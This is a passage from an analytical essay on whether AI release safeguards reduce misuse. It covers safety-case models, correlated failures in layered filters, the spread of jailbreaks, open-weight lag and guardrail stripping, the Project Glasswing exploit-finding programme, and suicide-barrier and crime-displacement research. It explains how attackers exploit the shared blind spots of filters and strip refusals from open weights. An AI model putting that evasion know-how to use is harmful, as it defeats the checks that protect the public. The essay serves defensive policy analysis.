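Safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the assistant adds from 0.94 a year to 0.10. If each attack killed 1,000 people, the expected number of added deaths would fall from 940 a year to 100. The developer could release the protected assistant only if T were at least 100.

As with marginal risk, help that novices can already get elsewhere doesn't count against the developer. If a rival's model already cut the time needed to 120 days, the protected assistant would add nothing by this measure.

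The model also depends on six assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues say are false, though they think a developer can adjust for them by choosing cautious values:

- No novice succeeds in under two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
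- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is doubtful, because a capable assistant may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. It could also help a novice do more damage, not just do it sooner.

Because safeguards may weaken after release, the developer keeps the red team working, lets it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and updates the risk estimate as results come in. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped write the safety case, describes this as a continuous signal of risk. Once the developer forecasts that risk will exceed T, it has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the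 assistant.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still had to carry out long projects, which would have left the developer time to restrict access. But the one-month limit is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, and the three-month lag comes from example settings, not from measurements of real danger. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which seems unlikely if the jailbreak makes the news.

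Clymer and colleagues call their method "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need few requests or happen quickly. Some cyberattacks are that fast. The Hugging Face intrusion took a weekend, so a response within a month would have come far too late.

### When layers share a weakness

People who recommend layered safeguards often multiply the layers' failure rates together. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first filter lets through 100. If the second filter's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it stops 90 of those, and 10 get through both.

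Now suppose that the developer trained both filters on similar examples, and that both miss the same 80 requests. Each filter still misses 100 when tested alone, but the second can stop at most 20 of the 100 that pass the first. At least 80 therefore get through, eight times as many as the multiplication predicted. An attacker who works out what those 80 requests have in common can write all of his requests that way and get them past both filters.

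*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains layered defence with the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The model is more reassuring about accidents, which depend on bad luck, than about misuse, because a determined attacker looks for the place where the holes line up.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers fail together in a related task, checking AI agents' proposed actions before they are carried out. A filter made of fixed text rules and an AI judge together missed 1.3 per cent of the actions they should have blocked, close to the 1.4 per cent predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5 per cent alone missed 5.2 per cent together, rather than the predicted 1.1 per cent. Adding the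 second judge still halved the misses. However, nobody in this test was adapting attacks to the filters, and the rules missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous actions in an area they were not written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven layers of safeguards on two small open-weight models, using attacks that adapted to each safeguard. One layer, a separate AI model that judged requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection on the main test model, cutting the attacks' success rate from 74 to 3 per cent. A second type of attack got past it 19 per cent of the time. Estimates based on testing each layer separately understated how many attacks would get through the combined layers. They also put the share of harmless requests refused at 60 per cent, when it was actually 83 per cent. Commercial systems may be better designed, but a developer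 that tests its layers separately could make both errors.

Layers can complement each other when they work differently. O'Brien and colleagues combined training-data filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material. The combination resisted some attacks better than data filtering alone. The same reasoning favours combining identity checks with filters, because wording that gets past a filter doesn't help someone pass an identity check. A third filter trained on the same examples as the first two would probably add much less.

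### One expert's work in many hands

Red-team hours measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but copying one takes much less. If an expert spends 200 hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 novices then use it, the search averages 12 minutes per novice. The novices' attempts are also no longer independent, since one discovery helps all of them at once. The safety case accounts for this by letting the red team use anything novices could find or buy. Once a jailbreak is public, the measured effort drops and the risk estimate rises.

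Developers also learn what to fix when a jailbreak is published. Anthropic works with outside firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and in 2025 it aimed to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of a discovery. One of its methods is to have an AI model write many variations of the new attack and then train a filter to block them. Anthropic found that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and helps somewhat less against different ones. Days to weeks is longer than the 24 hours in the safety case, but short compared with a weapons project that takes months.

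A jailbreak that a few people keep secret is more dangerous in this respect. The developer may not learn of it until monitoring detects its use, so those people have longer to exploit it. Paying for reports of jailbreaks is partly meant to make secrecy less attractive, but it works only on people who would rather have the money than the jailbreak.

### Who is left

The safety case covers novices, and stopping most of them may not prevent most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 novices would each do 1 unit of harm with a model's help and 10 experts would each do 500. Safeguards that stopped 95 per cent of the novices and 10 per cent of the experts would reduce total harm by only about 24 per cent, from 6,000 units to 4,550.

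| Group | People | Harm each | Total harm | People stopped | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Experts | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Everyone | 1,010 | | 6,000 | 951 (94%) | 1,450 (24%) |

The safeguards stop 94 per cent of the people but prevent only 24 per cent of the harm. Stopping the remaining 50 novices would raise the share of harm prevented to 25 per cent, whereas stopping one more expert would raise it to about 33 per cent. A developer that reports only how many people it stopped would make its product seem much safer than it is.

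The result depends on how much of the experts' harm comes from the model. If each of the ten experts could do 450 units of harm without AI and only 50 more with the model, and novices could do none alone, the model adds 1,500 units in total, of which the safeguards prevent 1,000, or 67 per cent. Developers have a reasonable case for concentrating on novices if experts gain this little. But experts may gain speed and scale as well as knowledge, and OpenAI counted help for experts as one of the two main ways ChatGPT agent could contribute to biological threats.

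Dividing everyone into novices and experts also leaves out the people in between. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. They know too much to count as novices in the safety case, and they can spot a wrong answer more easily than a novice can. Some work at the kind of institution that a developer would approve for fuller access, so a malicious person among them might not face the strictest filters.

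## The view that safeguards buy time, and how much they buy

Some people who study AI risk expect determined users to eventually get past today's safeguards or find an equally good model that has none. They still want safeguards because the delay gives software companies time to repair flaws, hospitals time to back up their records, and governments time to prepare for stronger models. Someone who gets dangerous help a year late may then do much less harm with it.

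### Adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out much of the reasoning. Refusal training, filters and staged release all change what AI can do or limit who can use it. Adaptation takes the capabilities as given and changes society so that they do less damage. Climate policy has the same division, since a country can both cut emissions and build higher sea walls.

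Their main reason for not relying on restrictions alone is that AI keeps getting cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. A government that tried to control every model above a fixed level would have to supervise smaller and smaller groups, and perhaps one day individual citizens. Some developers will also leave safeguards out on purpose. Mistral, a French company, released some of its models without them so that users could test and refine their own.

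Bernardi and colleagues illustrate adaptation with a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails tailored to particular employees. A company can make the attempt harder by keeping its staff's names and addresses off the web. It can make the emails less likely to work by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by storing false documents among the real ones, so that buyers can't trust the files.

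They recommend adaptation alongside restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since connected the two more directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders. Defenders who can use the best closed models have until the gap closes to act, because similar capabilities may then be available to anyone, without the safeguards.

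### What a delay is worth

Delay by itself mostly moves harm to a later date. If a ransomware gang gets a capable model in October instead of April, and a hospital is still running the same old software, the hospital still loses its files. Its patients were safer for six months, which has some value, but the attack does just as much damage when it comes. The delay has lasting value only if the hospital or its suppliers used those months to fix its weaknesses.

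Suppose that defenders get a new model first and use it to halve the number of unrepaired flaws every H months, and that attackers get an equal model L months after the defenders did. If harm is proportional to the flaws still open, the head start prevents this share of it:

1 − 2^(−L/H)

The repair speeds in the next table are invented. The head starts of two, four and seven months cover most current estimates of how far open-weight models trail.

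| Head start | Flaws halve every month | Every 4 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 29% | 11% |
| 4 months | 94% | 50% | 21% |
| 7 months | 99% | 70% | 33% |

A short head start is enough for a fast defender to get most of the benefit, which a slow defender would mostly miss even with a long one. If defenders have to wait for the model as long as attackers do, their repairs start late too and they have no head start. A developer that locks a dangerous model away from everyone therefore buys less time than one that lets defenders use it first.

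The formula favors defenders because it assumes that nobody writes new flawed software and that no stronger model finds flaws the last one missed. It also leaves out what attackers gain by waiting, since AI gets cheaper and each published repair reveals where a flaw was.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders make better use of time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. They may have different defenders in mind. An email provider that learns to block a new scam protects all its customers the same day, but each hospital has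 to update its own machines.

### How far open models trail

Safeguards on a closed model delay a person until he gets past them or an equally capable model appears without them. It is hard to predict when someone will get past them, but researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index of AI performance. For each major open-weight model, it counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Several leading open models were two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, by 175.

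The best open-weight model on his list is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out since. The 64-day figure is more useful for defenders, because it measures the time between the capability's public debut and its arrival in open weights. Defenders with early access may have had longer, since companies can reach a score privately before they release anything.

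The research group Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index. The group's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months as of October 2025. By May 2026, the group put the average since January at four months, with a score difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So the general gap was not closing over that period.

Such figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions.

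The lag in particular dangerous skills matters more for misuse than the general lag. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face had used, on 70 short hacking tasks, and it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The institute warned that GLM-5.2's result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

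How far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lags depends on the test. Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind on a combined index of hacking skills. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws. An attacker who needed only that skill would have had no reason to wait for the model to catch up on the other skills in the index.

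| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, leading open models at launch | 2–6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

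### How fast the price falls

Attackers who wait for open weights also have to pay to run them, and a lag measured in months leaves out that cost. AISI compared pairs of models at list prices on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that came out five months later and did about as well on the short tasks, cost $0.28, or about a forty-fifth as much. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

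Longer tasks showed a similar pattern. One run against AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Someone who can afford one run with a closed model could pay for about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Running a model on one's own computer is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home machine. Most people who want it will therefore rent computers or use a company that hosts it, and that company may keep records. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI within a year, so an attacker who wants the privacy of a home machine has to wait some extra months for a comparable model.

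### Stripped safeguards and missing knowledge

Once weights are public, refusal training adds almost no delay. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the *Financial Times* and a safety group called Alice took minutes to remove the safeguards from two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The altered models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon and building malware to steal card data, and wrote stories about child sexual abuse. Both models were well behind the best by then, and a model that answers a question about a weapon may still be wrong. But the result fits AISI's experience with newer models, whose safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests.

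Google responded that this is a known technical challenge for all open models, according to the Financial Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company, also cited in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), said Meta assesses what each open model can do before release and holds back any that it judges a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. These checks are the developer's last chance to control an open model.

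A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology with encouraging results. OpenAI used this method for its open GPT-OSS models. The AI researcher Kawin Ethayarajh told the Financial Times that it could make a model "naive", so that it fails to detect harmful use. That would be a real drawback in a hosted model, which the developer wants to detect suspicious requests. It matters less in an open model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals.

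Moonshot tried the method on hacking and published an unusually direct comparison. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting flaws as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Then it gave versions of the model up to three attempts at attacking recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

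| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material kept in | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, when it would have gained 57 without the removal. Most of the hacking ability apparently came with general programming skill, which no developer would give up.

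Moonshot, though, said it wanted only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and argued that such capabilities should spread gradually. By its own figures it succeeded, because the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's by almost five points and the released one scored about five points below DeepSeek's. That helps defenders only if other open developers show the same restraint. Maier also points out that the test is internal to Moonshot, so outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models that the company's argument depends on.

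### Project Glasswing

In early 2026 Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic did not release the model publicly but gave it to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could look for their own flaws before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. A few people used the model without authorisation, but it was not available to the public.

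The first discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that many other programs rely on, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

On 22 May Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

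Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and published figures for each stage of that work.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic's staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
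| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People checked some of the flaws the model flagged, and more than 90 per cent were real. If the unchecked ones are real at the same rate, the scan will have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the flaws reported to them and about 2 per cent of the expected total.

### Finding faster than fixing

The main objection to the claim that Glasswing used the time well rests on these numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 open-source projects and could confirm patches for 97, or 6 per cent. The Alliance adds that those 97 patches are less than 1 per cent of everything found. That comparison seems unfair, because the total includes the 10,000 flaws that partners found, mostly in their own software, but the patch count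 leaves out the partners' repairs.

The 6 per cent is harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview made flaws easy to find, but someone still has to reproduce each one, check that nobody has fixed it already, write it up, design a patch and persuade users to install it. Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. At the rate of the first six weeks, patching all 3,900 serious flaws would have taken more than six years.

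Anthropic had reasons to expect more patches than the count showed. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and less than half of that time had passed. Some also patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average may cover only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slow ones. The company conceded that part of the shortfall was real and that its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

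Patches can also help attackers, because a patch shows where the flaw was and anyone who hasn't installed it yet is exposed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from 8 of them without human help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic's publicly available models could do some of this too when the company switched their safeguards off. In October 2026 Epoch AI got the same kind of result from an open model, GLM-5.3, using Firefox patches that were visible in the browser's public code but had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If a defender takes a month to install a fix, a head start in finding the flaw may leave that defender worse off for that month.

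The best reply to the objection comes from defenders who control their own software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla employs the people who write the fixes and can send updates directly to users. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that a system for discovering flaws is "necessary but not sufficient". Mozilla's engineers had to connect it to the rest of their repair process, starting with sorting out duplicates. Mozilla's April post *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", whereas Mozilla had earlier aimed only to make attacks on Firefox very expensive.

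In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code, many times more than the open-source maintainers had patched. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can fix its own code at once, while volunteers have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. Anthropic also recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs.

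Firefox therefore belongs near the first column of the table of repair speeds, and many volunteer projects belong near the last. Organisations that install other people's software can be slower still, because they have to wait for someone else to finish the patch, and finding more flaws doesn't speed them up.

### How long the head start lasted

Similar closed models reached the public quickly. Epoch AI dates the general release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began, and AISI groups it with Mythos Preview as one of the two big jumps in hacking skill that month. It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview, because in May Anthropic still maintained that generally available models couldn't find the most sophisticated flaws or exploit them as well. Raschka's dates put the release of Claude Fable 5 around 9 June. Both models came with safeguards, so the head start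 continued over anyone those safeguards stopped.

Open weights have no such condition. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with it. Anthropic says a maintainer needs about that long to patch one serious flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organisations before they can use the models most capable of attacks.

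GLM-5.3 probably did not equal Mythos Preview overall. If open models lag closed ones by six to seven months, GLM-5.3, released in August, would match closed models from early in the year, and an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November. Defenders in Glasswing thus had between five and seven months before people outside could get comparable help without safeguards. The shorter figure applies to skills on which GLM-5.3 had already caught up. The blog post *a year to fix security*, written after the release of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, argued that Glasswing was running out of time and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

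Not every defender got the whole interval. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, by which time they had lost two months. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that any qualifying security team can apply for. A team that joined then and needed a month to install its first patches would have finished around when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

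## What research on physical barriers shows about determined people

A delay can help even if no defender uses it, because the person delayed may change their mind. The canyon comparison leaves this out because it assumes that anyone who intends to climb the rail will do so. Researchers have tested this assumption at real structures, mostly ones where many people have taken their own lives. Criminologists have studied a similar question about locks, cameras and police patrols.

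### Deaths at protected sites

Researchers can't randomly assign barriers to bridges, so they compare deaths before and after a barrier goes up. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 such comparisons, all from high-income countries. Most were of bridges, and a few were of cliffs and railways. Across all the sites, deaths fell from about 4.9 to 0.9 per site per year.

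The next table gives the pooled results for barriers used without other measures. A ratio of 1 means no change, and an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no change.

| Deaths counted | Rate after ÷ rate before | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same kind | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| At more distant sites of the same kind | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
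| At sites of another or unspecified kind | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| By the same method, anywhere in the area | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| By other methods | 1.04 | 0.90–1.22 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

Deaths at the protected sites fell by 91 per cent. Jane Pirkis, a co-author, had led a similar analysis of 18 studies in 2015. After removing one outlier, her team also found a 91 per cent fall where barriers restricted access. The two analyses share some studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

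The best-known recent case is the net at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, completed in January 2024. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025), in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, used the bridge authority's monthly records from 2000 onwards. Suicides averaged 2.48 a month before the work began, 1.83 during it and 0.67 in the first year afterwards, 73 per cent below the level before the work. Rodríguez (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%*, reports four suicides in 2025, none of them after May, compared with about 30 in an average year before the net.

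This case is close to the canyon comparison, because the net does not make a death at the bridge physically impossible. Deaths still fell steeply, though some of the fall may have other causes, since the yearly number peaked in 2013 and was already declining. The bridge's staff also stop people who appear to be in crisis. They did so 8 times a month before work on the net began and 11 times a month after it was finished. Among people who died or were stopped, the share who died fell from about 23 per cent to 6 per cent. Shin and colleagues suggest that the net may give staff more opportunity to intervene.

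A smaller South Korean study, *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*, separates the effects of detection and a barrier. The authorities first introduced a system to detect unusual behaviour. Staff intervened more often, but the change in deaths was not statistically significant. After the authorities added a barrier, deaths fell by 74 per cent, from 3.3 a year to 0.9. The study also found that fewer people at risk came to the bridge. It covered only 35 deaths, so the detection system may have helped more than the figures could show.

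Partial barriers had mixed results at the four bridges covered by *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2024). Deaths fell by 63 per cent at one bridge and 74 per cent at another, with no detectable reduction at the other two. A Swiss survey of 15 sites, *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings*, found an average reduction of 72 per cent, which is large but well short of what the best barriers achieve. The research therefore does not support a general claim that any obstacle deters people, since some barriers prevented nearly all deaths at a site and others made no measurable difference.

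### Whether people went elsewhere

A barrier could prevent every suicide at one bridge and save no lives, if everyone it stopped died by suicide elsewhere. This is the case where s equals 1 in the formula for people stopped.

If everyone had moved to another site, deaths by the same method across the whole area would have stayed level, but the pooled figures show a 23 per cent fall. The table's estimate for sites of another or unspecified kind is a 19 per cent rise, but this is uncertain because the interval runs from a small fall to a large rise. Too and colleagues point out that they could not adjust for population growth, which would push this figure up even if nobody had moved.

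An earlier pooled analysis, in 2013, found more deaths at other sites. Too and colleagues attribute that result mainly to one study of a bridge in Toronto. The Toronto researchers later repeated their study with a longer follow-up that included periods of both heavy and light media coverage of the bridge, and they no longer found the apparent shift to other sites.

It is harder to show that barriers reduce suicide overall, because the expected effect is small relative to the uncertainty in the data. If the method used at a site accounts for 5 per cent of all suicides, and barriers cut those deaths by 23 per cent, the total should fall by only about 1 per cent. The last row of the table shows no clear change in the total, with an interval running from a 17 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. That range is compatible with every prevented death being a life saved, and also with no lives being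 saved because people switched methods, as critics of barriers could argue.

In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), the Berkeley researcher Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes, and the rest had died by suicide or from other unnatural causes. If their intention had been fixed, far more of them would have died by suicide in the years that followed.

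Seiden's result is strong evidence that a suicidal crisis often passes, but weaker evidence about barriers. Everyone in his study was stopped by other people rather than by a barrier, and some probably received care afterwards. They may also have been less certain than the people nobody reached in time.

The most detailed test of displacement over a large area comes from Melbourne. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, used a register of every suicide in the state of Victoria from 2000 to 2019. One bridge had 95 deaths in the 110 months before work on a barrier began and none in the 105 months after it was completed. Deaths by the same method were 65 per cent lower than expected across the state, and were also lower than expected at other bridges.

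The 65 per cent figure depends heavily on how "expected" is defined. It is adjusted for population growth and a trend over time, and the unadjusted figures are much less striking. Deaths at places other than bridges rose from 93 to 143 between the two periods, although the adjusted figures showed no evidence of a change. As a share of all suicides in the state, deaths by this method fell from 4.6 to 3.6 per cent, or by about a fifth. That is close to the pooled estimate of 23 per cent and seems safer to rely on.

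The least encouraging evidence comes from Auckland, where the city removed a bridge's barrier and later restored it. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) reports that deaths at the bridge averaged 1.0 a year with the original barrier, 3.2 without it and zero after its return. But the citywide total for deaths of this type did not change, so some of the people who died at the unprotected bridge might otherwise have died elsewhere in the city, though the numbers are small. In Washington, where a second bridge stands next to a protected one, deaths at the second bridge barely changed.

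One reason people might not move to another site is that they had a particular place in mind. In Victoria, half of those who died at the Melbourne bridge had come from more than 14.9 kilometres away, while the median distance to other bridges was 3.1 kilometres. After the barrier went up, people did not start travelling further to other places. Too and colleagues suggest that some sites attract people because of their reputation or a personal meaning that other sites lack.

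### Whether crime moves elsewhere

Criminals are a closer match for people who misuse AI, because they want a result and mostly don't care where they get it. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2017; first published in 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 tests for side effects. In 26 per cent of the tests, crime moved, as when a burglar who finds one house locked robs the next. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the size of the effects. When crime moved to another area, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

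The 26 per cent is the share of tests that found any displacement. It does not mean that 26 per cent of the prevented crimes moved elsewhere, so it is not a suitable value for s.

A newer review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found displacement more often. It comes from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, and covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55 per cent) found some sign of it, and 30 of the 33 that looked for a diffusion of benefits found one. The displacement figure may be higher than the older review's partly because a study that ran several tests counts as positive if any one of them found displacement. Many of the studies had designs too weak to show that the measure caused the change.

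Both reviews have the most evidence on crime that moves to a different area, and most evaluators looked only at the streets next to the protected ones. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* partly fills this gap with 43 studies of measures in larger areas, where displacement was also uncommon.

Researchers know much less about criminals who change their methods, which is the closest parallel to switching AI models. CREST's examples suggest that professionals adapt. Pirates changed tactics when ships and waters were better guarded. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, some port employees began helping cocaine traffickers by sharing information, lending access cards or bypassing checks. Some offenders who thought a police patrol was temporary shifted their crimes to other times.

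Ordinary burglars appear to be less persistent. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, only 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity after being prevented from committing an offence. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. These are the burglars' own accounts, which may not match what they did.

### What carries over to AI models

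None of this research involved AI, so it applies to release safeguards only by analogy, but the analogy does undermine the canyon comparison's central assumption. Many people who intend an act, including some who have travelled a long way to do it, do not get past a barrier they could in principle defeat, and many of them do not look for another way. Intent is often temporary, and even people whose intent lasts may give up if the act takes more effort. A man who asks a chatbot about poisons in the week after a bitter divorce may no longer want to hurt anyone a month later. A teenager who wants a fake nude image of a classmate may lose interest if the first two tools refuse.

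The analogy is weaker in other respects, most importantly in how easy it is to try again. A burglar who fails has lost an evening and risked arrest, but someone whose prompt fails can reword it within seconds and usually risks nothing worse than losing an account. A delay at a bridge also gives staff time to reach the person and talk to him, whereas a refusal message seldom leads to any human contact. Bans and identity checks make retrying harder, so the research on barriers probably supports them better than it supports refusals alone.

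Model safeguards also differ from physical barriers in that novices can copy a jailbreak from an expert. If one burglar learns to defeat a type of lock, the next still has to do it himself at the door, with some risk of being seen. The studies of barriers count people who each had to make that effort, so they could badly understate how many would get past a model's safeguards.

Displacement is probably easier as well. People rarely feel attached to one model the way some feel drawn to one place, so any model with similar abilities will usually do. But a person banned from one service may wrongly assume that its competitors are watching him too, which would be a diffusion of benefits. Records of real AI misuse are better evidence on this than studies of bridges or burglaries.

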